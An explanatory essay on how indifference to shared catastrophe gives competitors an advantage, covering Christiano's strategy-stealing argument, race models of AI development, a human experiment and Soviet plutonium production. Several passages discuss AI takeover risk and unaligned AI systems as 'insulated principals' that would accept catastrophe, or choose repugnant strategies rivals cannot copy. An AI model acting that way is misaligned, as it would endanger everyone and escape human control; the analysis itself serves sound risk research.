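# The competitive advantage of accepting risks to everyone

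## Why indifference to catastrophe can be an advantage

Competitors sometimes have to choose between a careful way of gaining ground and a faster way that endangers everyone, bystanders included. A firm can release a product before it has finished the tests. A state can run a weapons plant without the usual safeguards. If the worst outcome is a *shared catastrophe*, a disaster that strikes everyone whoever caused it, then careful and careless competitors suffer alike, while only the careless ones collect the gain in speed. A *recklessness asymmetry* is the advantage that follows when one principal can use productive but dangerous strategies which others will not copy. (A *principal* is the person, firm or state whose goals a programme or an AI system serves.)

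Much of the recent thinking about this advantage grew out of the question of whether people who control most of the world's resources would keep most of their influence if AI systems with other goals controlled the rest. One hopeful answer is that they would, because they could do whatever the AI systems did. Indifference to catastrophe is one reason that answer might be wrong.

### Copying what a rival does

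The AI researcher Paul Christiano's post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives the fullest version of the hopeful answer. In his thought experiment, unaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Humans can expect about 99% of the future to go to things they like if, for every strategy the AI could use to shape the long run, a group of humans with similar resources has a counterpart that gains them about as much influence. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. The influence has to be flexible, because people do not yet know what they will eventually want to do with it. Many strategies easily meet this condition. For example, if an unaligned AI makes money in some clever way, an AI that works for humans can make money for them in the same way.

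The assumption relies on a theorem by Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Taylor considers a game in which players choose actions and then divide a fixed total of shares, under rules that treat all players alike. Suppose one coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1. It can form k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing coalition, and have each group use the opponents' strategy. Because the rules treat all players alike, each group expects as many shares as the opponents do, so the opponents can expect at most 1/k of the total. With k = 100, a coalition of 99% of the players can expect at least 99% of the shares. The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities, and one reply to Taylor points out that in some games a coalition just short of two-thirds cannot get more than half.

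The proof requires the majority to know the minority's strategy, which is already a demanding assumption. It also requires the total to stay fixed, and a shared catastrophe destroys the total. A majority that copies a profitable trade keeps its share of a constant total, but if it copies a dangerous shortcut, it may keep its share of a total that is now more likely to be lost.

### Why Christiano thought the problem minor

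Christiano lists "Recklessness" eighth among eleven ways the assumption could fail. Some agents might not care whether the world survives, and they can use "productive but risky strategies that more cautious agents cannot copy". He extends the point to smaller risks, such as making commitments that help in bargaining but might sacrifice part of the universe.

He did not think this was a big deal, because killing everyone on purpose seemed to him much easier than doing it by accident. Fewer people are trying to do it on purpose, but he guessed that the difference was too small to outweigh how much easier it seemed. He also called this a contingent fact about technology and said he could easily be wrong about it even at the time.

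This comparison is about where the risk of extinction comes from, so a conclusion about the size of a competitive advantage needs a further step. Presumably the step is that if accidental extinction is very hard to cause, hardly any useful strategy carries a noticeable chance of it, and a principal gains hardly anything by ignoring that chance. This is plausible for most technologies, but it has become difficult to defend for advanced AI, in good part because of Christiano's own later estimates.

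In November 2026, Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put it significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed, without precautions that would significantly slow them down. In a lecture a few days earlier, reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he had defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and people who want to stop them are about as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Such a takeover counts as an accident here because developers lose control of systems they meant to control. Precautions take time, so a developer that does not mind the accident can gain by leaving them out.

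These are one expert's judgments, and they do not directly contradict the 2019 post, which discusses AI systems with the wrong goals under a separate heading and ranks that failure as the most important of the eleven. But if a single year of AI development carries an accidental risk roughly that large, the old reason for setting recklessness aside no longer applies to the technology the post was about.

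The commenter Wei Dai noted that, according to the argument, accidents matter less than the danger from people who want everyone dead, yet its list of failures omits those people. Wei Dai wrote that some humans would end all life to end suffering and could build AI systems with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe "have an advantage" and said the case resembled recklessness. The danger that was supposed to outweigh recklessness is therefore an extreme form of it, since the principal does not see the catastrophe as a loss at all. Wei Dai also suggested that an AI might pick a repugnant strategy so that its rivals could not copy it, but Christiano was not sure that this was possible.

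In another comment, Lukas Finnveden described how a small competitor could act recklessly even if it wants the world to survive. Avoiding actions that raise the chance of extinction is a public good, because everyone benefits regardless of who holds back. Small groups have less incentive to hold back and benefit just as much when large groups do, so they may end up with more than their share of resources.

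### Whether a majority can stop a minority

At the end of the post, Christiano remarks that a large coalition does not have to copy anyone, because a majority "can simply stop a minority from doing something bad". This point may matter more than his estimate of the risk. A second theorem of Taylor's fits this point. It describes a game that rewards only the players who chose the most popular action. A majority can agree on a random action that outsiders have to guess, and with enough actions to choose from, the majority gets nearly all the reward.

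Real majorities would find it harder to stop the dangerous work. They have to notice it in time, and a minority that plans to gain from a shortcut has good reason to hide it. They also have to agree on what to do and find a way to stop the work without setting off the disaster. Christiano's seventh failure illustrates this last difficulty. Suppose 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it. The majority cannot make the same threat, since carrying it out would destroy what the majority wants. If the minority's threat is credible, using force may be the majority's worst option. Christiano had no strong view on how severe this problem was but could imagine it being a big deal.

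Stopping a minority has drawbacks even when it works. Preventing a whole class of dangerous projects requires someone to monitor and restrain many harmless ones, and whoever holds that power may abuse it or let the world stagnate. These drawbacks are worth accepting to prevent some dangers but not others.

With AI, the careful majority also might not stay a majority. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's worry that if the leading laboratories slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. Such a theft would give a reckless rival the resources that the majority needs to stop it. Christiano wants the laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks would take at least months, and he admits that few people share this view.

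### What a principal loses in a catastrophe

People call several quite different competitors indifferent to catastrophe, and the differences decide how much risk each will accept.

A careful principal wants to win but also places a good deal of value on a rival winning safely, so its *enmity* is low. Enmity measures how bad a competitor considers a rival's safe victory, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as catastrophe).

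A *growth maximizer* cares only about increasing its own resources and power. It gets nothing if a rival takes everything and nothing if everyone dies, so its enmity is 1. It is indifferent between those two outcomes, but it still has a reason to avoid a catastrophe, which would end its own chance of winning.

A principal is fully indifferent to a catastrophe that kills humans if its goals would survive it. An AI system that acts on its own goals and can carry on without people would be such an "insulated principal", as would the people Wei Dai describes who want nobody left. But a machine is not automatically insulated. As Christiano notes under the heading of human fragility, values implemented in machines rely on a lot of complex infrastructure, and a disaster that ended the power supply could end those values too.

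### A worked example

Suppose two principals compete and each has a 50% chance of winning. One of them can take a shortcut that raises its chance to 70% if no catastrophe occurs, but adds a probability p of a shared catastrophe that ends the contest for both. Winning is worth 1 and catastrophe 0. A rival's victory is worth 0.6 to the careful principal (an enmity of 0.4) and 0 to the growth maximizer.

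If nobody takes the shortcut, the careful principal expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If it alone takes the shortcut, it expects (1 − p) × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6) = (1 − p) × 0.88, which is more than 0.8 only if p is below about 9%. The growth maximizer compares 0.5 with (1 − p) × 0.7 and takes the shortcut if p is below about 29%. The insulated principal takes it at any p, because it loses nothing in the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would also remove its rival, it prefers a higher p.

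The general rule is short. A principal with enmity e, whose chance of winning would rise from q to q + d, takes the shortcut first if

p < de / (1 − (1 − q − d)e).

With e = 0 the threshold is zero, so a principal that would be just as happy with its rival's victory never takes the shortcut. For a competitor that is far behind, the shortcut might raise the chance of winning from 5% to 25%, the same 20 points as before. The careful principal's threshold then moves only a little, to about 11%, while the growth maximizer's jumps to 80% because it has so little left to lose. This is close to Finnveden's point about small groups, but the gap between the two thresholds suggests that being small is dangerous mainly when combined with high enmity.

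Now let the growth maximizer take the shortcut and give the careful principal a chance to respond, with the original odds. If it holds back, it wins 30% of the contests that reach an end and expects (1 − p) × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6), or (1 − p) × 0.72. If it takes the shortcut too, the odds return to 50%, but there are now two independent chances of disaster, and it expects (1 − p)² × 0.8. Copying the rival pays only if p is below 10%. At p = 15% the four possible outcomes look like this:

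| Who takes the shortcut | Careful principal expects | Growth maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| Only the growth maximizer | 0.612 | 0.595 |
| Only the careful principal | 0.748 | 0.255 |
| Both | 0.578 | 0.361 |

At this level of risk, the growth maximizer does better with the shortcut whatever its rival does, and the careful principal does better without it. So only the growth maximizer takes the shortcut, and the careful principal loses 0.188 as a result, of which 0.12 comes from the danger itself and 0.068 from its worse odds of winning. If the careful principal copied the shortcut, it would recover the 0.068 but lose another 0.102 from the added danger.

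The growth maximizer can exploit its rival's caution only when the risk, p, is between 10% and 29%. In that range, it can take the shortcut and expect the careful principal not to follow. Above 29%, the growth maximizer no longer wants the shortcut, though an insulated principal still would. Below 10%, the careful principal will also take the shortcut, which leaves the growth maximizer with less than if both had held back, so it has reason not to start. This deterrent depends on each side seeing what the other does and being able to respond quickly. If they must choose without seeing each other's choice and p is 5%, both take the shortcut and do worse than if both had held back, with the careful principal expecting 0.722 instead of 0.8.

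A growth maximizer can sometimes win without taking the dangerous shortcut or risking catastrophe. The careful principal gets 0.6 if it concedes the contest, and a growth maximizer that has already won has no use for the shortcut. Once p exceeds about 17%, the careful principal does better by conceding than by holding back and hoping. In the upper part of the band, then, the growth maximizer could win just by showing that it is ready to take the shortcut.

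The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the careful principal values the growth maximizer's victory at 0.6. If it valued that victory at less than about 0.45, it would copy the shortcut even at a risk of 15%, and at a value of 0 it would do so up to 40%. Fear of a rival can therefore lead to the same behavior as indifference to catastrophe. Whether 0.6 is sensible depends on who the rival is. A company that wants only to get bigger might leave most people alive and reasonably free, whereas an AI system that turned every resource into further growth might leave very little that anyone else values.

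The other assumption is that the two risks are independent. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which the danger depends only on the least careful player, so copying that player adds no risk and everyone does it. Under that rule, copying in the example would yield 0.68 at p = 15% and beat holding back. The careful principal should consider how much danger its own shortcut would add to the danger already present. If it would add less than 10%, copying is the better choice, however large the existing danger is.

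### Matching, deterring and forbidding

A careful principal can respond to a reckless one in three broad ways. One is *matching*, which means taking the same risks to keep up. Matching restores the odds, but in the example it is a mistake at any independent risk above 10%.

*Deterrence* means preventing an act by credibly threatening a response that would leave the actor worse off than if it had refrained. At p = 15%, the shortcut gains the growth maximizer 0.095, so the expected penalty would have to be larger than that. A threat to match the shortcut would be enough, because the growth maximizer would get 0.361 instead of the 0.5 it gets from restraint. But the growth maximizer has no reason to believe the threat. Once the shortcut is under way, the careful principal will hold back, because that gives it 0.612 and matching gives it only 0.578. The careful principal therefore needs a different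 penalty that it would be willing to impose. Against an insulated principal, the penalty must also fall on something other than human survival, such as the machines that principal runs on.

*Prohibition* works through a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor at once. A rule against the shortcut would return the careful principal to 0.8. Whether the growth maximizer wants such a rule depends on what it expects its rival to do without one. If it expects its rival to match, it expects to gain 0.139 from the rule and may sign willingly. If it expects its rival to hold back, it expects to lose 0.095 and will comply only under enforcement. An insulated principal gains nothing from having the danger removed, so any rule that binds it must rely on enforcement from the start.

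## What models and an experiment say about racing under shared risk

In the previous section's worked example, each side could only take or leave a single shortcut with a fixed danger. Economists and political scientists have built models in which competitors choose how careful to be and respond to one another. Nearly all of these models give every competitor the same stake in avoiding disaster. For example, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race to artificial general intelligence and leaves to future research the case where ruin is worse for one player than for the other. The models therefore need some adjusting before we can learn much from them about a player that does not mind the catastrophe.

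### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took. A team gets 1 from its own success, 0 from a disaster and 1 − e from a rival's success, where e is enmity. The larger μ is, the more winning depends on capability rather than on taking fewer precautions.

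Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it now runs more danger in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

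s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%, because each team is less likely to win and so bears less of the danger it adds. If the two teams halve their enmity, the chance of disaster falls to zero. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors mean more danger, since splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed.

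Information can also raise the danger. Suppose every team's capability is public, the leader chooses safety level s, and the second-best team is behind by Δ. To win, the second team must choose a safety level of at most s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it concedes, it gets s(1 − e), where e is enmity. It will concede only if s is no higher than Δ/e, so in a close race the leader has to give up almost all its precautions. With two teams, μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the formulas give a 0% chance of disaster when no team knows any capability, even its own, 33% when each team knows only its own and 42% when all capabilities are public.

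This order changes when μ = 1 and enmity is 0.5. The three figures are then 0%, 56% and 42%, so public information is safer than private information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds the same in its own model, except in races where a small lead almost decides the outcome. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. The effect of adding teams can also reverse when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, because a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is good enough not to need the risk.

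Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their equations are also easy to solve for two teams with different enmities. The table shows results for μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, with the careful team's enmity set at 0.5. The numbers in the last two rows come from this extension, not from the paper.

| Opponent of the careful team | Careful team's safety | Opponent's safety | Opponent's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
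|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another careful team | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Growth maximizer (enmity 1) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 60% | 28% |
| Insulated principal | 0.33 | 0 | 78% | 93% |

The growth maximizer gains only ten percentage points and still takes most of the available precautions. The insulated principal takes none, and its victory means certain disaster for the careful team. The careful team then has little reason to stay careful, so it gives up two-thirds of its safety for a better chance of winning. Matching the rival in this case is partly a way of protecting everyone, although it does not protect them much.

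### When a laggard gambles

The race in that model takes place in a single step, whereas *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait. Each state's knowledge of a technology grows by chance through three levels, and at the highest level it can use the technology safely. Before that, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The payoff is 0 for winning and −e for losing, and a disaster gives both states −1.

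Over a broad range of settings, a state that is behind deploys early if its enmity toward its rival, multiplied by the chance that its immature technology would end the race in victory or disaster, is above a threshold. Above the threshold, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. Below the threshold, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. A state that is hopelessly behind is therefore fairly harmless, and so is one that could accept its rival's victory. Stafford and colleagues think the United Kingdom would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, whereas Russia might. The leader may also deploy early in response, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

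Making the technology safer can increase the overall danger by encouraging states to deploy it. In one modeled example, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is ahead. Reducing the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore make the race more dangerous overall.

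The paper assumes that both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster. A laggard that did not mind the disaster at all would presumably deploy at once, however poor its technology. But safety improvements would not make such a state more reckless, because it would already be using its most dangerous version.

### How much time a careful developer loses

These models do not measure time in months. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does. Gan, an economist, follows AI developers through a "takeoff period". Capability F is 0 when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering and 1 when a model surpasses human scientists in every field. In between, it grows at the rate

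dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK).

K is the developer's computing power, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of it that goes to capability research. The factor φ(F) is the productivity of that research, which rises tenfold over the period because better models help build the next ones. Because of the square root, quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace.

The danger at each moment is a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not happened yet:

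λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, and k(F) × dF/dt is the danger of training stronger models, which grows with the pace. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which builds up over time and reduces both dangers. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Going slower leaves more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability, but it also means living with dangerous models for longer. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of the extra learning outweighs the risk from the longer exposure.

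The capability equation has a simple solution. If a research share of 50% leads to F = 1 in 18 months, a share x gets there after T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.5/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

If a developer halves its research share to x = 0.25, the right side is about 3.59 and T is 22.1 months, only about four months longer than at full speed. The developer reaches the later stages with more computing power than it would have had at full speed, which makes up for much of the delay.

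### Why developers race anyway

Gan then models three developers ("labs") that each choose a research share. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have, and each lab's work contributes a third of the industry's hazard. If there is no catastrophe, every lab keeps a business worth B, and the winner of the contest also gets a prize worth 3B. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

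A rule that slowed every lab equally would not change any lab's odds of winning. The labs would then accept another month of delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which equals the monthly discount rate. A racing lab would require a cut of 8.3 points, 33 times as much. Discounting accounts for 0.25 points of this. Another 0.5 points come from what Gan calls the hazard externality, because each lab counts only its own third of the danger. The remaining 7.5 points arise because a lab that slows down alone is less likely to win the prize.

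| | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, removing the contest between labs cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. If each lab is first made to count all the danger of its own research, the chance already falls to 33%, so removing the contest after that lowers it by less. Because the two forces multiply each other, the effect of each depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, or 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

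The direction of these results seems more trustworthy than their size, because most of the inputs are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes the 50% research share and then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose it, so the 18 months are an input to the model, while the 69 months are a result. Gan also assumes the growth of computing power, the size of the prize and an equal split between the two kinds of danger. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if full speed carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no contest of this kind makes labs choose a 50% research share. The common rule maximizes the labs' own value, and a rule that counted harm to everyone else might be slower still.

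One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If it drops to the research share set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit achieves when it binds all three labs. Gan draws the same lesson for voluntary pledges such as the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

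### What an indifferent developer gains

The labs in this model are already fairly selfish. They count only their own commercial stake. A lab that loses the contest keeps a quarter of what the winner has, so its enmity, as defined in the previous section, is 0.75. What follows, about a lab that ignores the catastrophe altogether, is an inference from Gan's equations.

Such a lab would raise its research share to the maximum of 95% and finish in 14.6 months. If its two rivals are racing at 50%, its chance of winning the prize is 39% instead of 33%. If they keep to the pace of the common rule, its chance is 97%. Recklessness therefore gives a lab a much larger advantage over rivals that are trying hard to be safe than over rivals that are already reckless.

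On these numbers, the careful labs' best response to the reckless lab is to speed up somewhat but still go far slower than it does. If the reckless lab's research share is 95%, the chance of catastrophe is about 45% when the other two keep to the slow pace and about 77% when they race at 50%. Counting only its own business and its chance of the prize, each careful lab can expect about 0.48B at the slow pace, about 0.41B from racing, and about 0.55B at an intermediate research share of 7.7%.

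### When danger restrains both sides

Gan's labs pick one research share and keep it, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) can change speed at any time and see each other do so. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Outside progress in safety raises a capability threshold at speed g, a fraction of the firms' maximum development speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, but above it a disaster can permanently end both firms' profits.

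The two firms can race or "pace", which means keeping level with the threshold. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this danger as the effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold as harmful as it actually is.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot sustain lasting restraint.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone.
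- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

The factor 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gets from racing instead of pacing. Multiplied by α, it gives the extra growth in profit from racing against a given rival, and restraint is better when the danger outweighs that growth. In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead expects a payoff of 0.3448 if it races and 0.3396 if it slows down until its rival catches up. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if they could settle on pacing.

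Two growth-maximizing firms that care only about their own losses can restrain each other if the danger to both is large enough. This result is more hopeful than Gan's, and much of the difference arises because each firm can see the other slow down and can respond.

That advantage shrinks if firms can hide new models. If a rival learns of a new model only after a time L, a firm can race unseen and build a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival reacts. If the danger is moderate, pacing survives only when L is below some limit. If the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, although racing also becomes possible again. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten the delay. This is consistent with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because they studied a different kind of information. Their teams learn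 how able their rivals are before making a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond.

### A rival that never stops

For a firm that loses nothing in a disaster, the effective hazard is zero, so it would race however great the real danger is. This is an inference, but an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), treats nearly the same case. In its model, firms can permanently stop developing, but a "crazy type" never stops. In the main numerical example, a firm's expected payoff is 10 if both stop at once, 1.18 if both race forever and 0.74 if it stops while its rival races on. A firm that knows its rival will never stop should therefore keep racing, even though disaster is then certain eventually.

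Usually a firm does not know whether its rival is rational. In the same example, a disaster would come after one unit of time on average, and suppose it takes two units on average to notice that a rival has stopped. If a firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Above about 17%, the firm does better to stop first and hope that the rival follows. With instant detection, the second threshold drops to about 5%. These thresholds are low because a joint stop is worth so much more than any other outcome, so a careful firm should be slow to conclude that its rival cannot be persuaded.

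In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a lead also gives a firm reason to slow down for a while when the danger is above the upper cutoff, even if its rival always races. The leader alone determines how dangerous the frontier is until the rival catches up, after which slowing down no longer makes anyone safer.

In Gan's model, a lab's best response to a reckless rival is to hold back, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* it is to keep racing. As in the earlier worked example, it matters whether copying the rival adds danger. Every lab adds its own danger in Gan's model, but only the most advanced firm does in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Which assumption fits AI better depends on the kind of accident. If the main danger is that some developer loses control of its system, a second careless developer makes that more likely. If the danger comes from anyone reaching a certain level of capability, a second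 developer at that level may add little.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country pauses even while its rival races if it thinks a catastrophe would be bad enough. Below that threshold, it races because it fears the rival's first-mover advantage. A country that did not mind the catastrophe would never reach its threshold, but the other country might still reach its own and pause alone.

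### People in a simulated race

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and analyzed the choices of 172 pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

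Choosing Unsafe put only the player who chose it at risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. Participants did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict how they played. Members of the 10% group, which the researchers added later, seem to have chosen Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, although one figure caption in the paper has the opposite.

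The more interesting findings come from unplanned analyses. The clearest is that people copied their opponents. In a model that also accounts for the player's own last move and position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After rounds in which both had played Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result is statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models, and barely so (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the pattern disappears or slightly reverses. Since each move depends on everything that happened before, Fernández Domingos and Han caution against treating any of these associations as causal.

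Participants who copied their opponents may simply have been playing well, given the payoffs. Suppose each player sticks to one choice for nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 60%. Two Safe players expect about 59 points each, and two Unsafe players about 27 each. If one player chooses Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player expects about 49 points and the Safe player about 5. So each player does best by matching the other's choice, and the same is true when the maximum risk is 90%.

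In a follow-up with language models, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that the models' strategies in this game were more extreme than the human players'.

Neither experiment involved a shared catastrophe. A participant who copied an Unsafe opponent added nothing to the opponent's danger and did not have to weigh harm to anyone else. Stafford and colleagues found that their main results also hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, except that a state then has no reason to deploy early just to prevent its rival's accident. This is some reason to expect similar pressure to copy whether or not the danger is shared. But when it is shared, copying can put everyone at greater risk, and neither experiment tested whether people would hold back for that reason.

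## Soviet plutonium production and the speed it gained from unsafe work

The time that dangerous work saves in a real race is much harder to determine than the gain from a dangerous move in a laboratory game, which the experimenter sets. Mayak, a plant in the southern Urals, made the plutonium for the first Soviet atomic bomb. Its managers knowingly let workers receive radiation doses far above the official limit and discharged radioactive waste into a river that people drank from. Its American counterpart, Hanford in Washington State, protected its workers much better.

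Both programmes worked the same way. A reactor irradiated uranium and turned a small part of it into plutonium. A chemical plant then dissolved the fuel and separated the plutonium, and metallurgists shaped it for a bomb.

### The safer programme was faster

| Stage | Hanford | Mayak |
|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | March 1943 | November 1945 or May 1946 |
| First reactor runs | September 1944 | June 1948 |
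| First plutonium | February 1945 | February 1949 |
| First bomb test | July 1945 (Trinity) | August 1949 |
| Total time | 28 months | 39 to 45 months |

The date work began at Mayak is uncertain. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* (Wieser, Vasilenko and colleagues, 2014) dates the first work on the reactor to November 1945. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) puts the start of the plant's construction in May 1946.

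On either date, Hanford was faster at every stage, although its engineers were doing everything for the first time. But the United States had an undamaged economy and far more uranium, and by the end of February 1945 it had three reactors designed for 250 megawatts each, while Mayak started with one of 100 megawatts. Because of these differences, we cannot use the comparison to measure how much time unsafe work saved. It does show that a programme could be very fast without such high doses, and that Mayak's shortcuts did not make up for the Soviet disadvantages.

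Hanford is a better benchmark for the treatment of workers than for the treatment of neighbours. In its first years it released hundreds of thousands of curies of radioactive iodine into the air, largely because it processed fuel soon after taking it out of the reactors. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity.)

### What Mayak's workers received

Hanford and the Soviet plant had similar official dose limits. The American wartime limit was 0.1 roentgen a day, or about 30 a year. *The Formation of the Atomic Industry in the Urals* (Bochkareva, 2020) gives the Soviet limit as 30 rem a year, while *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (Kosenko, 2010) gives it as 15 roentgens. For gamma rays the two units are nearly equal, and about 100 of either in a short time can cause radiation sickness. The plants differed in how seriously managers took the limit. Most recorded doses at Hanford were a small fraction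 of it.

At Mayak's reactor, a third of the staff received twice the yearly radiation limit in 1949, and a fifth received more than five times as much as the limit, according to Bochkareva. At the chemical plant, 600 workers under medical observation averaged 140 rem in 1950 and 190 rem in 1951. Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* gives a lower average of 113 rem for that plant in 1951. *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010* (Deltour, Tretyakov and colleagues, 2015) reports an average of around 20 rem a year or higher across the whole workforce until 1953. These averages probably differ so much because they cover different groups.

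Rabl (2012), in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957*, counts 17,245 workers who received radiation overdoses between 1948 and 1958. Medvedev cites official data listing 2,089 diagnoses of radiation sickness among workers while Mayak was establishing production. He adds that prisoners had no dosimeters and that no statistics exist for them or for the soldiers who built the plant, so the true totals must be higher.

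Later death rates are a poor measure of how much the work harmed people. Deltour and colleagues found that between 1998 and 2010, workers from the three main types of plant had lower death rates than Russians in general. But people fit enough for such jobs tend to live longer anyway, and living conditions in Mayak's closed city were better than in most places. Also, 34% of those working there in the 1950s left the city during that decade, some because of the severe working conditions.

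### Shortcuts in the plants

Mayak's designers scaled up laboratory methods and left much of the development work until the plants were running. Kosenko writes that operators had to shut down the reactor one day after it started because uranium had fused to the surrounding graphite. They restarted it about two weeks later, before they had finished dealing with the accident, and soon had another accident. According to Bochkareva, the managers then ordered repairs with the reactor running because a shutdown might have made them miss the deadline. This saved about two weeks if the second shutdown would have lasted as long as the first. Staff handled most later accidents the same way, so they probably saved more time in total.

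Another shortcut was to process fuel early. The rules required irradiated fuel to wait for more than 20 days while its short-lived radioactivity decayed, but Kosenko reports that staff did not always follow them. Skipping the wait brings the first batch forward by about three weeks. It does little for later batches, because a fixed delay does not change how much plutonium the plant can deliver each month.

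Managers also removed washrooms and decontamination rooms from the building plans against scientists' advice, citing pressure from above. As a result, people worked in their own clothes and swallowed radioactive material with their food. Leaving out these rooms must have saved very little time, since the site had 45,000 builders in 1948.

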